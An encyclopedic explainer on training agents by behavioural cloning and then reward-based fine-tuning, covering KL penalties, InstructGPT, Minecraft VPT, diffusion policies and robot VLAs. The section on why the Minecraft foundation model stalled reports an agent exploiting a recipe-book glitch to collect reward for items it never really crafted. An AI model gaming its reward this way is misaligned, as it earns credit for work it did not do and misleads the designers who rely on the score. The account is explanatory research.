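# Fine-tuning an imitation-learned policy with reinforcement learning

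## What does it mean to clone an agent and then train it on reward?

Fine-tuning an imitation-learned policy with reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent in two stages. In the first stage, called behavioural cloning, the agent learns to copy recorded demonstrations of a task, usually by people. The result is called the cloned policy, or clone. In the second stage, called reward training, the agent attempts the task itself, receives a numerical score for what it does, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence as standard practice in fields from robotics to language.

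The recipe is fairly old. AlphaGo, the Go program of *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), learned first from the games of human experts and then from games against itself. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, used the recipe to train a simulated five-fingered robot hand, and noted that the general idea was already not new. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, applied it to the video game Minecraft, with online videos of people playing as the demonstrations. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to make InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that follows written instructions. The recipe has since been applied to vision-language-action models (VLAs),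 large robot policies that take images and an instruction and output movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trained a VLA that folds laundry and makes espresso. *ExToken* (2026), another paper on VLAs, presents demonstrations and reinforcement learning as the two ordinary ways to improve one.

### The two objectives

A two-armed robot has to pull a T-shirt from a basket, fold it and stack it. The robot's *state* at each moment is what its cameras show and where its joints are. It takes an *action*, here a command to the joints and grippers, and the state changes. A *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. One attempt from start to finish is a *trajectory*. Each step has a numerical *reward*, and the sum of the rewards along the trajectory is the *return*.

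*A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual formal version, the Markov decision process. This process adds a rule for how likely each next state is and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. It also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Camera images do not quite satisfy this assumption, since a sleeve may be hidden under the shirt, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that they adopt it for simplicity.

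Behavioural cloning turns demonstrations into a supervised learning problem. The data $D$ are pairs of a state $s$ and the action $a$ that the demonstrator took there. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. If there were few enough states to list in a table, the solution would be a matter of counting. Suppose the demonstrators reached a certain state ten times and folded the left sleeve first on seven of them; the clone would then start with the left sleeve 70 percent of the time. For a state that no demonstrator visited there is nothing to count, and the tabular clone that Wagenmaker and colleagues analyse picks among all actions at random. A neural network extrapolates from similar states instead, sometimes well and sometimes badly.

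Reward training has a different target, the expected return

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],$$

meaning the average return over the trajectories $\tau$ that the policy itself produces. No demonstration appears in this formula. The source of the data differs too, as *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) stresses for language models: cloning works from a fixed set of somebody else's actions, while reinforcement learning of the usual kind is on-policy, so that its data come from the current policy and change as the policy changes.

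Amin and colleagues chose a simple reward for the laundry robot. It receives a penalty of 1 for every step, no further penalty if it succeeds, and a large fixed penalty if it fails. The return therefore depends only on whether the attempt succeeded and how long it took.

The person giving the demonstrations might handle the shirt gently and hold the arms still whenever a child comes near the table. Cloning copies these actions, along with the person's fumbles and hesitations. The data doesn't include the person's reasons, so nothing marks the stop for the child as important and the hesitation over a stuck sleeve as an accident. The cloning objective also doesn't measure whether the shirt ended up folded, which is why Rajeswaran and colleagues hold that pure imitation cannot exceed the demonstrator's ability.

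The reward has the opposite limits. It can favour a fold quicker than any that a person demonstrated, but two successful attempts of equal length score the same even if one yanked the shirt, and stopping for the child registers only as lost time. Designers can add conditions to the reward, as Amin and colleagues did in one version of the task by counting a shirt as folded only if the collar faced up, but they have to think of each condition first. Without such conditions, a policy can succeed in odd ways. When Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a simulated hand on reward without any demonstrations, it gripped a hammer strangely and used its wrist in an odd way to unlatch a door. They judged this by watching, and concede that such oddness is hard to quantify.

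### How a score changes a policy

A score supplies no correct action to copy, so the learner has to find good actions by trial and error. In a policy-gradient method, the current policy makes a batch of attempts, drawing its actions at random according to its own probabilities. For every action it took, the algorithm computes the change in parameters that would make that action more probable in that state. It multiplies each change by a weight reflecting how well things went, averages the results, and moves the parameters a small distance in that direction:

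$$g = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)\,\hat{A}_t^i .$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $T$ the number of steps in each, and $\hat{A}$ the weight. The update makes actions with a positive weight more probable and actions with a negative weight less probable. The new policy then makes new attempts. If demonstrations replace the robot's own attempts and every action gets the same positive weight, the formula becomes the cloning gradient. Because of this similarity, Rajeswaran and colleagues can add terms from the demonstrations and terms from the robot's attempts in a single update.

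The simplest weight is the return, but it is noisy. Under the laundry reward almost every return is negative, so the update would push down nearly every action the robot tried, some harder than others, and it would take many attempts for the differences to emerge. Subtracting a baseline, the return expected from that state, reduces this noise. The result is called the *advantage* of the action.

A critic is a second learned function that estimates this expectation. Suppose the critic's estimate for a crumpled shirt is $-300$, meaning 300 more steps to a finished fold. Ten steps later the robot has shaken the shirt flat, and the estimate is $-250$. Those ten steps gave a total reward of $-10$. The estimated advantage of the shake is then $-10 - 250 + 300 = +40$, so the update makes the shake more probable, long before the outcome of the attempt is known. But a critic can be wrong. Arulkumaran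 and colleagues describe using one as a trade of more bias for less variance, because the updates vary less from batch to batch but are skewed by the critic's errors. A critic can also be used without policy gradients. Amin and colleagues train one much like the one in this example, but use it to label actions as good or bad and then do supervised training on the labelled data.

### Why clones go astray

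A clone that agrees with the demonstrator 99 times in 100 can still do much worse than the demonstrator over a long task. Demonstrations mostly show states that a competent person reaches. Once the robot lets a sleeve slip in a way no demonstrator did, it enters a state that the data hardly cover. Its next action is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong action takes it further from the states in the demonstrations. This is called compounding error, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of it back to 1988 and the beginnings of imitation learning. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hand by cloning 25 demonstrations per task, and it could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail.

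*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how bad this can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the *demonstrator* visits, and let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. Over a task of $T$ steps, the clone's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. The bound grows with the square of $T$ because there are $T$ occasions for a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ remaining steps. With one error in 10,000 actions, the bound is 1 for a task of 100 steps and 100 for a task of 1,000 steps. The laundry robot's controller issues 10,000 joint commands in 200 seconds, and for a task of that many steps the bound is 10,000, which guarantees nothing because the total cost cannot exceed the number of steps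 anyway.

This is the worst case, in which the clone never recovers from a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems attain it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the result for a deterministic demonstrator, who always takes the same action in the same state. Ross and colleagues also show that where recovery is easy, the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$, provided the error rate is low in the states the *learner* visits. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims for this by having the demonstrator label those states with the right action, so a demonstrator must be available throughout training.

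*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later proved that a clone's loss need not grow quadratically with the length of the task. The proof assumes that training maximises log-probability, as in the formula above, that the same network is used at every time step, and that this network can represent the demonstrator, who is deterministic. Under these assumptions, the upper bound on the loss grows only linearly with the length of the task. If the total reward also stays within a fixed range however long the task is, the loss need not grow at all. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the clones worse.

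*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a worse result for robots, whose actions are real numbers such as joint angles. The error of a smooth, deterministic clone can grow exponentially with task length, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances by itself. The walker also has continuous actions and showed no such growth, so this result, too, describes the hardest cases. Policies can avoid the exponential growth by committing to a short sequence of actions at a time or by sampling from richer distributions. Plain cloning can also avoid it if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. The $T^2$ bound is probably best taken as a warning about long tasks and narrow demonstrations, and it does not predict how well a particular clone will perform.

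Reward training addresses the problem because the agent starts out behaving like the clone, so its attempts include the states that follow the clone's mistakes. In those states, an action that recovers the sleeve earns a higher return than one that does not.

### The KL penalty

The same freedom allows the policy to abandon demonstrated behaviour that people wanted to keep. A common restraint is to charge the policy for moving away from the clone. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In a given state, for a policy $\pi$ and a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it is

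$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} .$$

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Suppose that the robot can either lift the shirt gently or tug it, and that the clone lifts with probability 0.8 and tugs with probability 0.2. Tugging is faster, and reward training shifts the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence from the clone is

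$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} = -0.277 + 0.659 = 0.382 \text{ nats}.$$

The order of the two policies matters, since swapping them changes the sum to 0.335. In the order used here, the penalty is very large if the trained policy often takes an action that the clone almost never takes.

A KL penalty subtracts $\beta$ times this divergence from the expected reward, where $\beta$ is a number that the designers choose. Let a tug earn 1 and a gentle lift 0. The outcomes for three policies are then:

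| Probability of tugging | Expected reward | KL from clone (nats) | Net, $\beta=0.5$ | Net, $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the clone) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.382 | 0.409 | −0.164 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.609 | 0.195 | −2.219 |

With the weaker penalty, the shift to 0.6 improves on the clone, but tugging every time is slightly worse. According to a known formula for the optimum, the best policy here tugs about 65 percent of the time. With the stronger penalty, neither change improves on the clone. The calculation doesn't account for gentleness, so the penalty is the same for a change that ruins shirts and one that nobody would mind if they are equally far from the clone.

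### The same recipe for text

Language models fit this scheme with little change. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. The new state is the old one with that token added, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. A trajectory is a complete answer, and the most important reward often comes only at the end.

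Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers by raising the log-probability of each token given everything before it. That is the cloning objective, with the writer of the answer as demonstrator, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SFT in exactly those terms. To make InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 in this way on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors also ranked between four and nine alternative answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Reward training then used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient algorithm that restrains the size of each update, to maximise the average of

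$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

for prompts $x$ and the model's own answers $y$. Averaged over those answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the clone. The penalty was there to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model.

The main difference from the laundry robot is that the reward is learned. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that this is done because qualities such as politeness or tone are hard to capture in a single correct response, while people can easily say which of two answers they prefer. The resulting score only estimates what a particular group of contractors liked. It is a proxy reward, a quantity that training maximises in place of what the designers want. The number of steps it takes to fold a shirt is also a proxy reward.

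## Why does a cloned start speed up learning?

Suppose a task has 20 steps, with four possible actions at each step, and the policy receives a reward of 1 at the end only if every action was right. A policy that picks at random succeeds with probability $(1/4)^{20}$, or about once in $10^{12}$ attempts. A clone that picks the right action 95 percent of the time at each step succeeds with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent.

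If every attempt in a batch fails and returns 0, the baseline and all the advantages are also 0, so the policy gradient update leaves the parameters unchanged. An attempt that went wrong at the first step scores the same as one that went wrong at the last, so the failures don't show which actions were good. After a single success, the update can raise the probability of all 20 actions that led to it.

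Computing the gradient exactly, instead of estimating it from attempts, would hardly help the random policy. If $p$ is the probability of the right action at each step, the expected return is $p^{20}$ and its slope is $20p^{19}$. The slope is about $7\times10^{-11}$ for the random policy ($p=0.25$) and about 7.5 for the cloned policy ($p=0.95$).

The clone doesn't have to be very good:

| Right action at each step | Success rate | Average attempts for 100 successes |
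|---|---|---|
| 25% (random) | 1 in $1.1\times10^{12}$ | $1.1\times10^{14}$ |
| 50% | 1 in 1.05 million | 105 million |
| 80% | 1.2% | 8,700 |
| 95% | 36% | 280 |

The table applies to errors that are spread evenly across the steps. A clone that is perfect at 19 of 20 steps but never takes the right action at the remaining one always fails, so its coverage (the probability it gives to the actions that a good policy needs) matters at every step.

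### The theory of distribution mismatch

In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) describe a line of states with a goal at the right-hand end. In each state, two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right. With 50 states, an agent that chooses at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until then any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. This is close to the gradient's true size, but it doesn't show which direction to change the policy in.

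They also prove a bound that covers such cases. Let $V(\pi)$ be the average reward per step under policy $\pi$, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$, and let $d_\pi(s)$ be the similarly discounted share of its time that the policy spends in state $s$. Suppose that, averaged over the states $\pi$ visits, even the best choice of actions would have an advantage of less than $\varepsilon$. Then, for an optimal policy $\pi^*$,

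$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{d_\pi(s)} .$$

A policy with little left to gain in the states it visits is guaranteed to be near the optimum only if it spends enough time in every state that an optimal policy visits. The ratio on the right measures this *distribution mismatch*. Suppose one wrong action in the 20-step task puts the agent off course for good. The random policy then reaches the twentieth decision once in $4^{19}$ attempts, while the optimal policy always reaches it, so the ratio there is about 275 billion for the random policy, compared with 2.65 for the 95 percent clone.

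Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, relate mismatch to the length of training. They measure mismatch against $\mu$, the distribution of states where training attempts begin. For a basic form of gradient ascent, the number of updates that guarantees a near-optimal policy grows with the square of the mismatch, so ten times the mismatch means a hundred times as many updates for the same guarantee. According to *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), the mismatch is infinite if $\mu$ gives zero probability to any state in the distribution it has to match.

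These results don't apply to every algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of states on which the gradient shrinks exponentially with the chain's length, but algorithms that seek out unfamiliar states can solve the same chain efficiently. They also show that natural policy gradient, which rescales each update, avoids the dependence on mismatch if its gradients are exact. Exact gradients require knowing the advantage of actions even in states the agent rarely visits. When the algorithm must approximate those values, the mismatch multiplies the approximation error.

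The theory also fits a clone only loosely. Kakade and Langford suggest starting attempts from states chosen using prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go. Demonstrations contain such knowledge, and a clone uses it to reach those states from the ordinary start. But the clone's behaviour can change with the first update, while a chosen start distribution stays fixed throughout training. In another of their examples, which has two states, the policy at first spends 20 percent of its time in one of them. Learning in the other state makes the agent stay there more, so the 20 percent falls to about one part in ten million and progress stalls for a long time. A clone can likewise stop reaching useful states during reward training, which is one form of the forgetting that makes some cloned agents worse before they improve.

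### Practising on its own mistakes

The gradient also shows how reward training repairs compounding error. For a policy with a separate adjustable score for each action in each state, Agarwal and colleagues give the gradient for action $a$ in state $s$ as proportional to

$$d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a),$$

where $A$ is the advantage. The first factor is the time that the *current* policy spends in the state. In cloning, the corresponding weight is how often the demonstrator visited it, which may be never.

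A clone that chooses correctly on 95 percent of steps makes an average of one mistake per 20-step attempt. If it can recover from these mistakes, a hundred attempts give it about a hundred chances to practise recovering, mostly from the mistakes it makes most often. But it can learn a recovering action only if it already gives that action some probability $\pi(a\mid s)$.

In *Relay Policy Learning* (2019), Gupta, Kumar and colleagues used reward training to improve a cloned policy for a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. Each task had four parts, such as opening the microwave, moving the kettle, turning on the light and sliding a cabinet open. They first trained a two-level policy to imitate 400 demonstration sequences, with the upper level setting short-term goals for the lower. This clone completed 2.4 of the four parts on average and finished the whole task 21.7 percent of the time, compared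 with less than 9 percent for simpler one-level clones. Reward training then raised the success rate substantially across 17 tasks. A two-level agent trained from scratch learned more slowly and reached a much lower success rate.

### Video PreTraining in Minecraft

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration of the exploration argument. Their agent played Minecraft from the screen image, choosing mouse and keyboard actions 20 times a second. Even when it is already facing a tree, the agent must attack 60 times in a row to collect one log. They estimated the chance that a naive random policy does this at $(1/2)^{60}$, about one in $10^{18}$.

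The team collected about 270,000 hours of online video and filtered it down to about 70,000 hours of ordinary play. The videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so the team paid contractors to play while software logged their actions, and trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This network predicted key presses with 90.6 percent accuracy. Behavioural cloning on the labelled videos produced what they call the foundation model. In an hour of play, the foundation model made 0.19 crafting tables on average, against 5.44 for the contractors, and it got no further along the sequence of tools.

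The goal for reward training was a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. This usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The player has to turn logs into planks and sticks, build a crafting table, and make wooden and stone pickaxes. A furnace then smelts iron ore into ingots for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. The team rewarded items all along this route:

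| Tier | Items, with the number rewarded | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, 11 cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 for each full set or single item |
| Coal | 5 coal, 16 torches | 2 for each full set |
| Iron | 3 ore, 3 ingots, iron pickaxe | 4 for each full set or single item |
| Diamond | diamonds, diamond pickaxes (no limit) | 8/3 per diamond, 8 per pickaxe |

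The rewards for everything up to and including the iron pickaxe add up to 24. Even with these rewards along the way, thousands of actions can separate one from the next. The rewards can also mislead the agent. The quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but this leaves behind the crafting table that the agent needs for a stone one. A good player picks up the table first, and a policy cloned from human play may already do the same.

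The team compared three starting points: a randomly initialised network, the foundation model, and an "early-game model". The early-game model was the foundation model after further cloning on videos of the first minutes of play, which the team found with search terms such as "let's play episode 1". This extra cloning added no new skills, but the model used existing ones more often, collecting 4.3 times as many logs and making 2.5 times as many crafting tables.

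| Start | Reward per episode | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | almost none | a few sticks from breaking leaves; never collected logs reliably |
| Foundation model | about 13 | iron ore and furnaces, but no ingots |
| Early-game model | about 25 | iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| Early-game model, no KL penalty | low | logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only |

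Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57 percent of episodes, found diamonds in 15 percent and made the diamond pickaxe in 12 percent. The trained agent made an iron pickaxe and found diamonds more often than they did, but made the diamond pickaxe much less often.

In the run without a KL penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only the four items that its clone could already make. Baker and colleagues think that while the agent was improving at these, it lost skills that had not yet earned any reward, such as making a wooden pickaxe. Their penalty puts the clone first in the KL divergence, the reverse of the order used for InstructGPT, so it becomes large when the trained policy stops doing something that the clone does. They also reduced the penalty slightly after each round of updates, to about 14 percent of its initial strength by the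 end of training. This protected the clone's skills early on and let the policy depart from them later.

The comparison is imperfect because the runs also differed in other settings. The run without the penalty used a learning rate about seven times lower, because at the standard rate it did not even learn to collect logs. The team chose the best of five rates, so this difference was probably unavoidable, but the penalty may have helped partly by keeping large updates stable. The run from a random start had no clone to stay close to, and received a bonus for varied actions instead. Each result also comes from a single training run. These limitations are unlikely to explain the gap between almost no reward and 25.

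### Why the foundation model stalled

The foundation model's training videos showed people smelting iron, but fine-tuning it with reinforcement learning never produced an ingot. In 2022 Baker and colleagues suggested that the clone was too unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had the right materials. This is the same as the 20-step problem, but it occurs at a single stage of a longer task.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives a different explanation. A Minecraft player who clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment sees the item appear without having made it. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it. According to this account, the agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way and then had no real table on which to make a pickaxe. The original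 researchers believed this was the main reason for the failure. They thought the early-game model avoided the problem because its videos showed so many people crafting properly.

The two accounts disagree about how far the agent got. Dharna and colleagues describe it as failing before the first pickaxe, whereas the 2022 paper reports that it mined iron ore, which in Minecraft requires a stone pickaxe. They may be describing different runs. Under either explanation, the clone's frequent behaviors at the start determined what reward training could build on. Greater initial skill was not enough by itself. In preliminary runs with a different reward scale, Baker and colleagues also started from a clone of contractors building houses. This clone could already make stone tools and learned faster at first, but the early-game model overtook it after 800,000 episodes.

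### Minecraft agents since 2022

Later agents have gone further, using several methods. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds by reinforcement learning from scratch, so demonstrations are not essential for that task. But a random start might still fail with the interface and algorithm of the 2022 experiments.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, kept the cloned start but trained their agent, Dreamer 4, without practice in the real game. Dreamer 4 first learns a world model, a network that predicts the next images from the agent's actions. It then clones recorded play, and finally trains on reward inside the model's predictions, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the frozen clone. It obtained an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of attempts and a diamond in 0.7 percent, while cloning alone obtained the pickaxe in 0.6 percent and never obtained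 a diamond. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reported that four general-purpose AI agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 short programs to control their characters and received text in return. This goes far beyond obtaining a diamond pickaxe, but it provides little evidence about learning from pixels and key presses, because the agents used neither.

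### Finding reward and saving samples

A clone can speed up learning in two ways. It can lead the agent to a reward that it would otherwise never find, and it can reduce the practice the agent needs once it is finding reward regularly. The Minecraft experiments are strong evidence for the first. They don't measure the second, because the agent that started from random weights never made a pickaxe, which leaves no episode count to compare. Even from the clone, practice took about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or some 230,000 hours of play, more than three times the length of the videos.

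In other tasks, the agent can find reward without demonstrations. A game of Go produces a winner even when both players move at random, which is one reason AlphaGo Zero could do without human games. The simulated hand of Rajeswaran and colleagues learned to use a hammer from reward alone, so demonstrations could reduce the practice needed on that task but were not required to find the reward. The kitchen robot probably gained in both ways, since it learned faster and ended up performing better than the agent trained from scratch.

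The boundary depends on the number of attempts. In the 20-step task, a clone that is right half the time at each step succeeds about once in a million attempts. It would probably succeed once or twice in 1.4 million attempts, and almost certainly not at all in ten thousand.

Some of the speed-up may come from the clone's ability to recognise what is on screen, rather than from its good actions. A clone trained on 70,000 hours of Minecraft video has already learned to recognise trees, menus and tools, while a randomly initialised network has to learn this during reward training. Baker and colleagues suggest that their method could be a good way to learn such visual representations. Their comparison changed both the visual layers and the choice of actions at once, so it cannot separate the two effects. Keeping the clone's visual layers and resetting the layers that choose actions would help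 to do so.

Designers can also make reward easier to find by rewarding partial progress, as the Minecraft team did, but a good clone reduces the need for this. Gupta and colleagues found that, after cloning, a reward for completing the goal worked much better than one based on the remaining distance to it. They attribute this to local optima, which are policies that no small change improves although much better ones exist. A completion reward is less likely to leave the agent stuck in one, provided that the agent already succeeds often enough to learn from it.

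## How can reward training change a cloned policy?

Designers can use the reward to train every weight in the cloned network, or they can freeze the network and train something smaller beside it. Robotics has produced the widest range of approaches. A robot policy may have billions of weights, and practice on a real arm takes time and wears down the hardware. The clone also often does most of the task well already, so retraining all of it to correct errors of a few millimetres can be wasteful.

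### Changing every weight

The most direct method is to update all the clone's weights with the policy gradient, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. They used PPO, which compares each action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that collected the data, and removes the incentive to change it beyond a set limit. If the limit is 20 percent, a good action stops contributing to the update once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value.

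This comparison needs the probability of the chosen action. A language model computes that for every token it writes, and so does a VLA that outputs its movements as tokens. For a diffusion policy, now a common type of robot clone, no practical formula gives it. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise from them in up to 100 steps, until an action remains (usually a *chunk* of several consecutive movements). The design copes well with demonstrators who disagree. If half of them steer left round an obstacle and half steer right, a policy that predicts one average action with some spread heads straight for the obstacle, while a diffusion policy goes left on some attempts and right on others. But many different noise sequences can end in the same action $a^0$, and its probability is an integral over all of them:

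$$\pi_\theta(a^0\mid s)=\int \mathcal{N}(a^K;0,I)\prod_{k=0}^{K-1}p_\theta(a^{k}\mid a^{k+1},s)\;da^1\cdots da^K .$$

*Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) gives this as the reason that PPO cannot fine-tune a diffusion policy directly.

Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, get round the problem by treating every denoising step as a decision of its own. Each step draws a slightly cleaner version of the action from a Gaussian distribution. The network supplies the mean and a fixed schedule supplies the spread, so the probability of a single step is easy to compute. Leaving out PPO's limit on the update, the gradient of their method, DPPO, is

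$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma_d^{\,k}\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(a_t^{k}\mid a_t^{k+1},s_t)\Big].$$

The inner sum runs over the denoising steps that produced the action at time $t$. Each step uses the advantage $\hat A_t$ of the finished action, and the factor $\gamma_d < 1$ gives noisier steps less influence.

The drawback is a much longer chain of decisions. Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Policy Decorator* that a task with 200 actions and 100 denoising steps per action yields one reward per 20,000 denoising steps if the reward comes only at the end. Ren and colleagues shorten the chain by training only a copy of the network, which carries out the last denoising steps (10 out of 20, for instance), while the frozen original carries out the early ones. For policies that work from camera images, they switch to a sampler that needs only five steps.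 They also keep the noise in each step above a minimum, because the policy explores through that noise.

In the hardest test, a robot arm had to attach one leg to a piece of furniture. The policy first learned to imitate 50 simulated demonstrations, then trained on reward in simulation, and then ran on a real arm with no further training. It succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts. A policy that outputs a single Gaussian, trained in the same way, succeeded 88 percent of the time in simulation but never on the real arm, where it moved jerkily. With an added loss for departing from the clone, the Gaussian policy succeeded only 53 percent of the time in simulation, but 50 percent of the time on the real arm.

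Ren and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how the two kinds of policy explore. A Gaussian policy adds noise to the finished action. A diffusion policy adds noise at each denoising step, and the later steps push the result back towards actions like those in the demonstrations, so the policy mostly tries modest variations on what people did. However, DPPO did slightly worse than the Gaussian policy on one version of a lamp-assembly task, and the team suspects that rougher exploration helped there.

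### Keeping the demonstrations in the update

The added loss that rescued the Gaussian policy has a long history. The demonstrations that Rajeswaran and colleagues cloned for their hammering hand did show how to hit the nail, but a clone that keeps dropping the hammer has little use for that part of them. Once reward training has made the grip reliable, the same recordings become useful again. Their method, the demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), therefore keeps the demonstrations $D$ in the update:

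$$g_{\text{aug}}=\sum_{(s,a)\in\rho_\pi}\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a)\;+\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,w_k ,$$

$$w_k=0.1\times0.95^{\,k}\times\max_{(s',a')\in\rho_\pi}A^\pi(s',a').$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ is the batch of the policy's own attempts and $k$ is the number of updates so far. The left-hand sum is the ordinary policy gradient and the right-hand sum is the cloning gradient. Every demonstrated action gets the same weight, because weighting each by its own advantage, though ideal, would require extra attempts to measure it. The shared weight starts at a tenth of the highest advantage in the batch and falls to about a hundredth by the 45th update. Rajeswaran and colleagues reason that the demonstrations are at least as good as the policy's own actions early in training but would hold the policy back later.

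The table gives the simulated practice needed to reach 90 percent success, in hours of robot time:

| Task | DAPG, reward for success only | No demonstrations, hand-designed reward | No demonstrations, reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball to a target | 5.77 | 98 | never |
| Hammer in a nail | 6.1 | 50 | never |
| Open a door | 4.67 | 16.2 | never |
| Turn a pen in the hand | 3.33 | 96 | 322 |

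DAPG thus learned faster from a simple reward than reinforcement learning alone did from one that rewarded intermediate progress. The pen demonstrations came from a policy trained earlier with reinforcement learning, because people in virtual reality could not feel the pen. That row therefore provides little evidence about human demonstrations. The table compares the whole method with training on reward alone, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the cloned start from that of the extra term. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later applied the method to physical robot hands.

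A cloning loss can also keep a policy tied to the real world while it practises in a simulator. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, collected 20 to 50 real demonstrations of each of four tabletop tasks and generated 1,000 simulated ones per task. They first cloned a mixture of the two. Then they trained on reward in the simulator, minimising

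$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{real}}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ falls as the simulated reward rises and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the cloning loss on the real demonstrations. Unlike the weight in DAPG, $\beta$ has no built-in decay. Simulated images and physics differ from real ones throughout training, so the policy needs reminders of the real ones until the end.

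They tested two VLAs on a real arm, with these average success rates:

| Training | OpenVLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Cloning real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| The same, then reward training with the real-data loss | 64.0% | 66.1% |

Opening a drawer was the hardest task for the clones. Reward training raised OpenVLA's success rate on it from 0 to 35 percent and $\pi_{0.5}$'s from 10 to 65 percent. These figures are rough because, for each VLA, Shi and colleagues tested only one trained policy per condition, with 20 drawer attempts.

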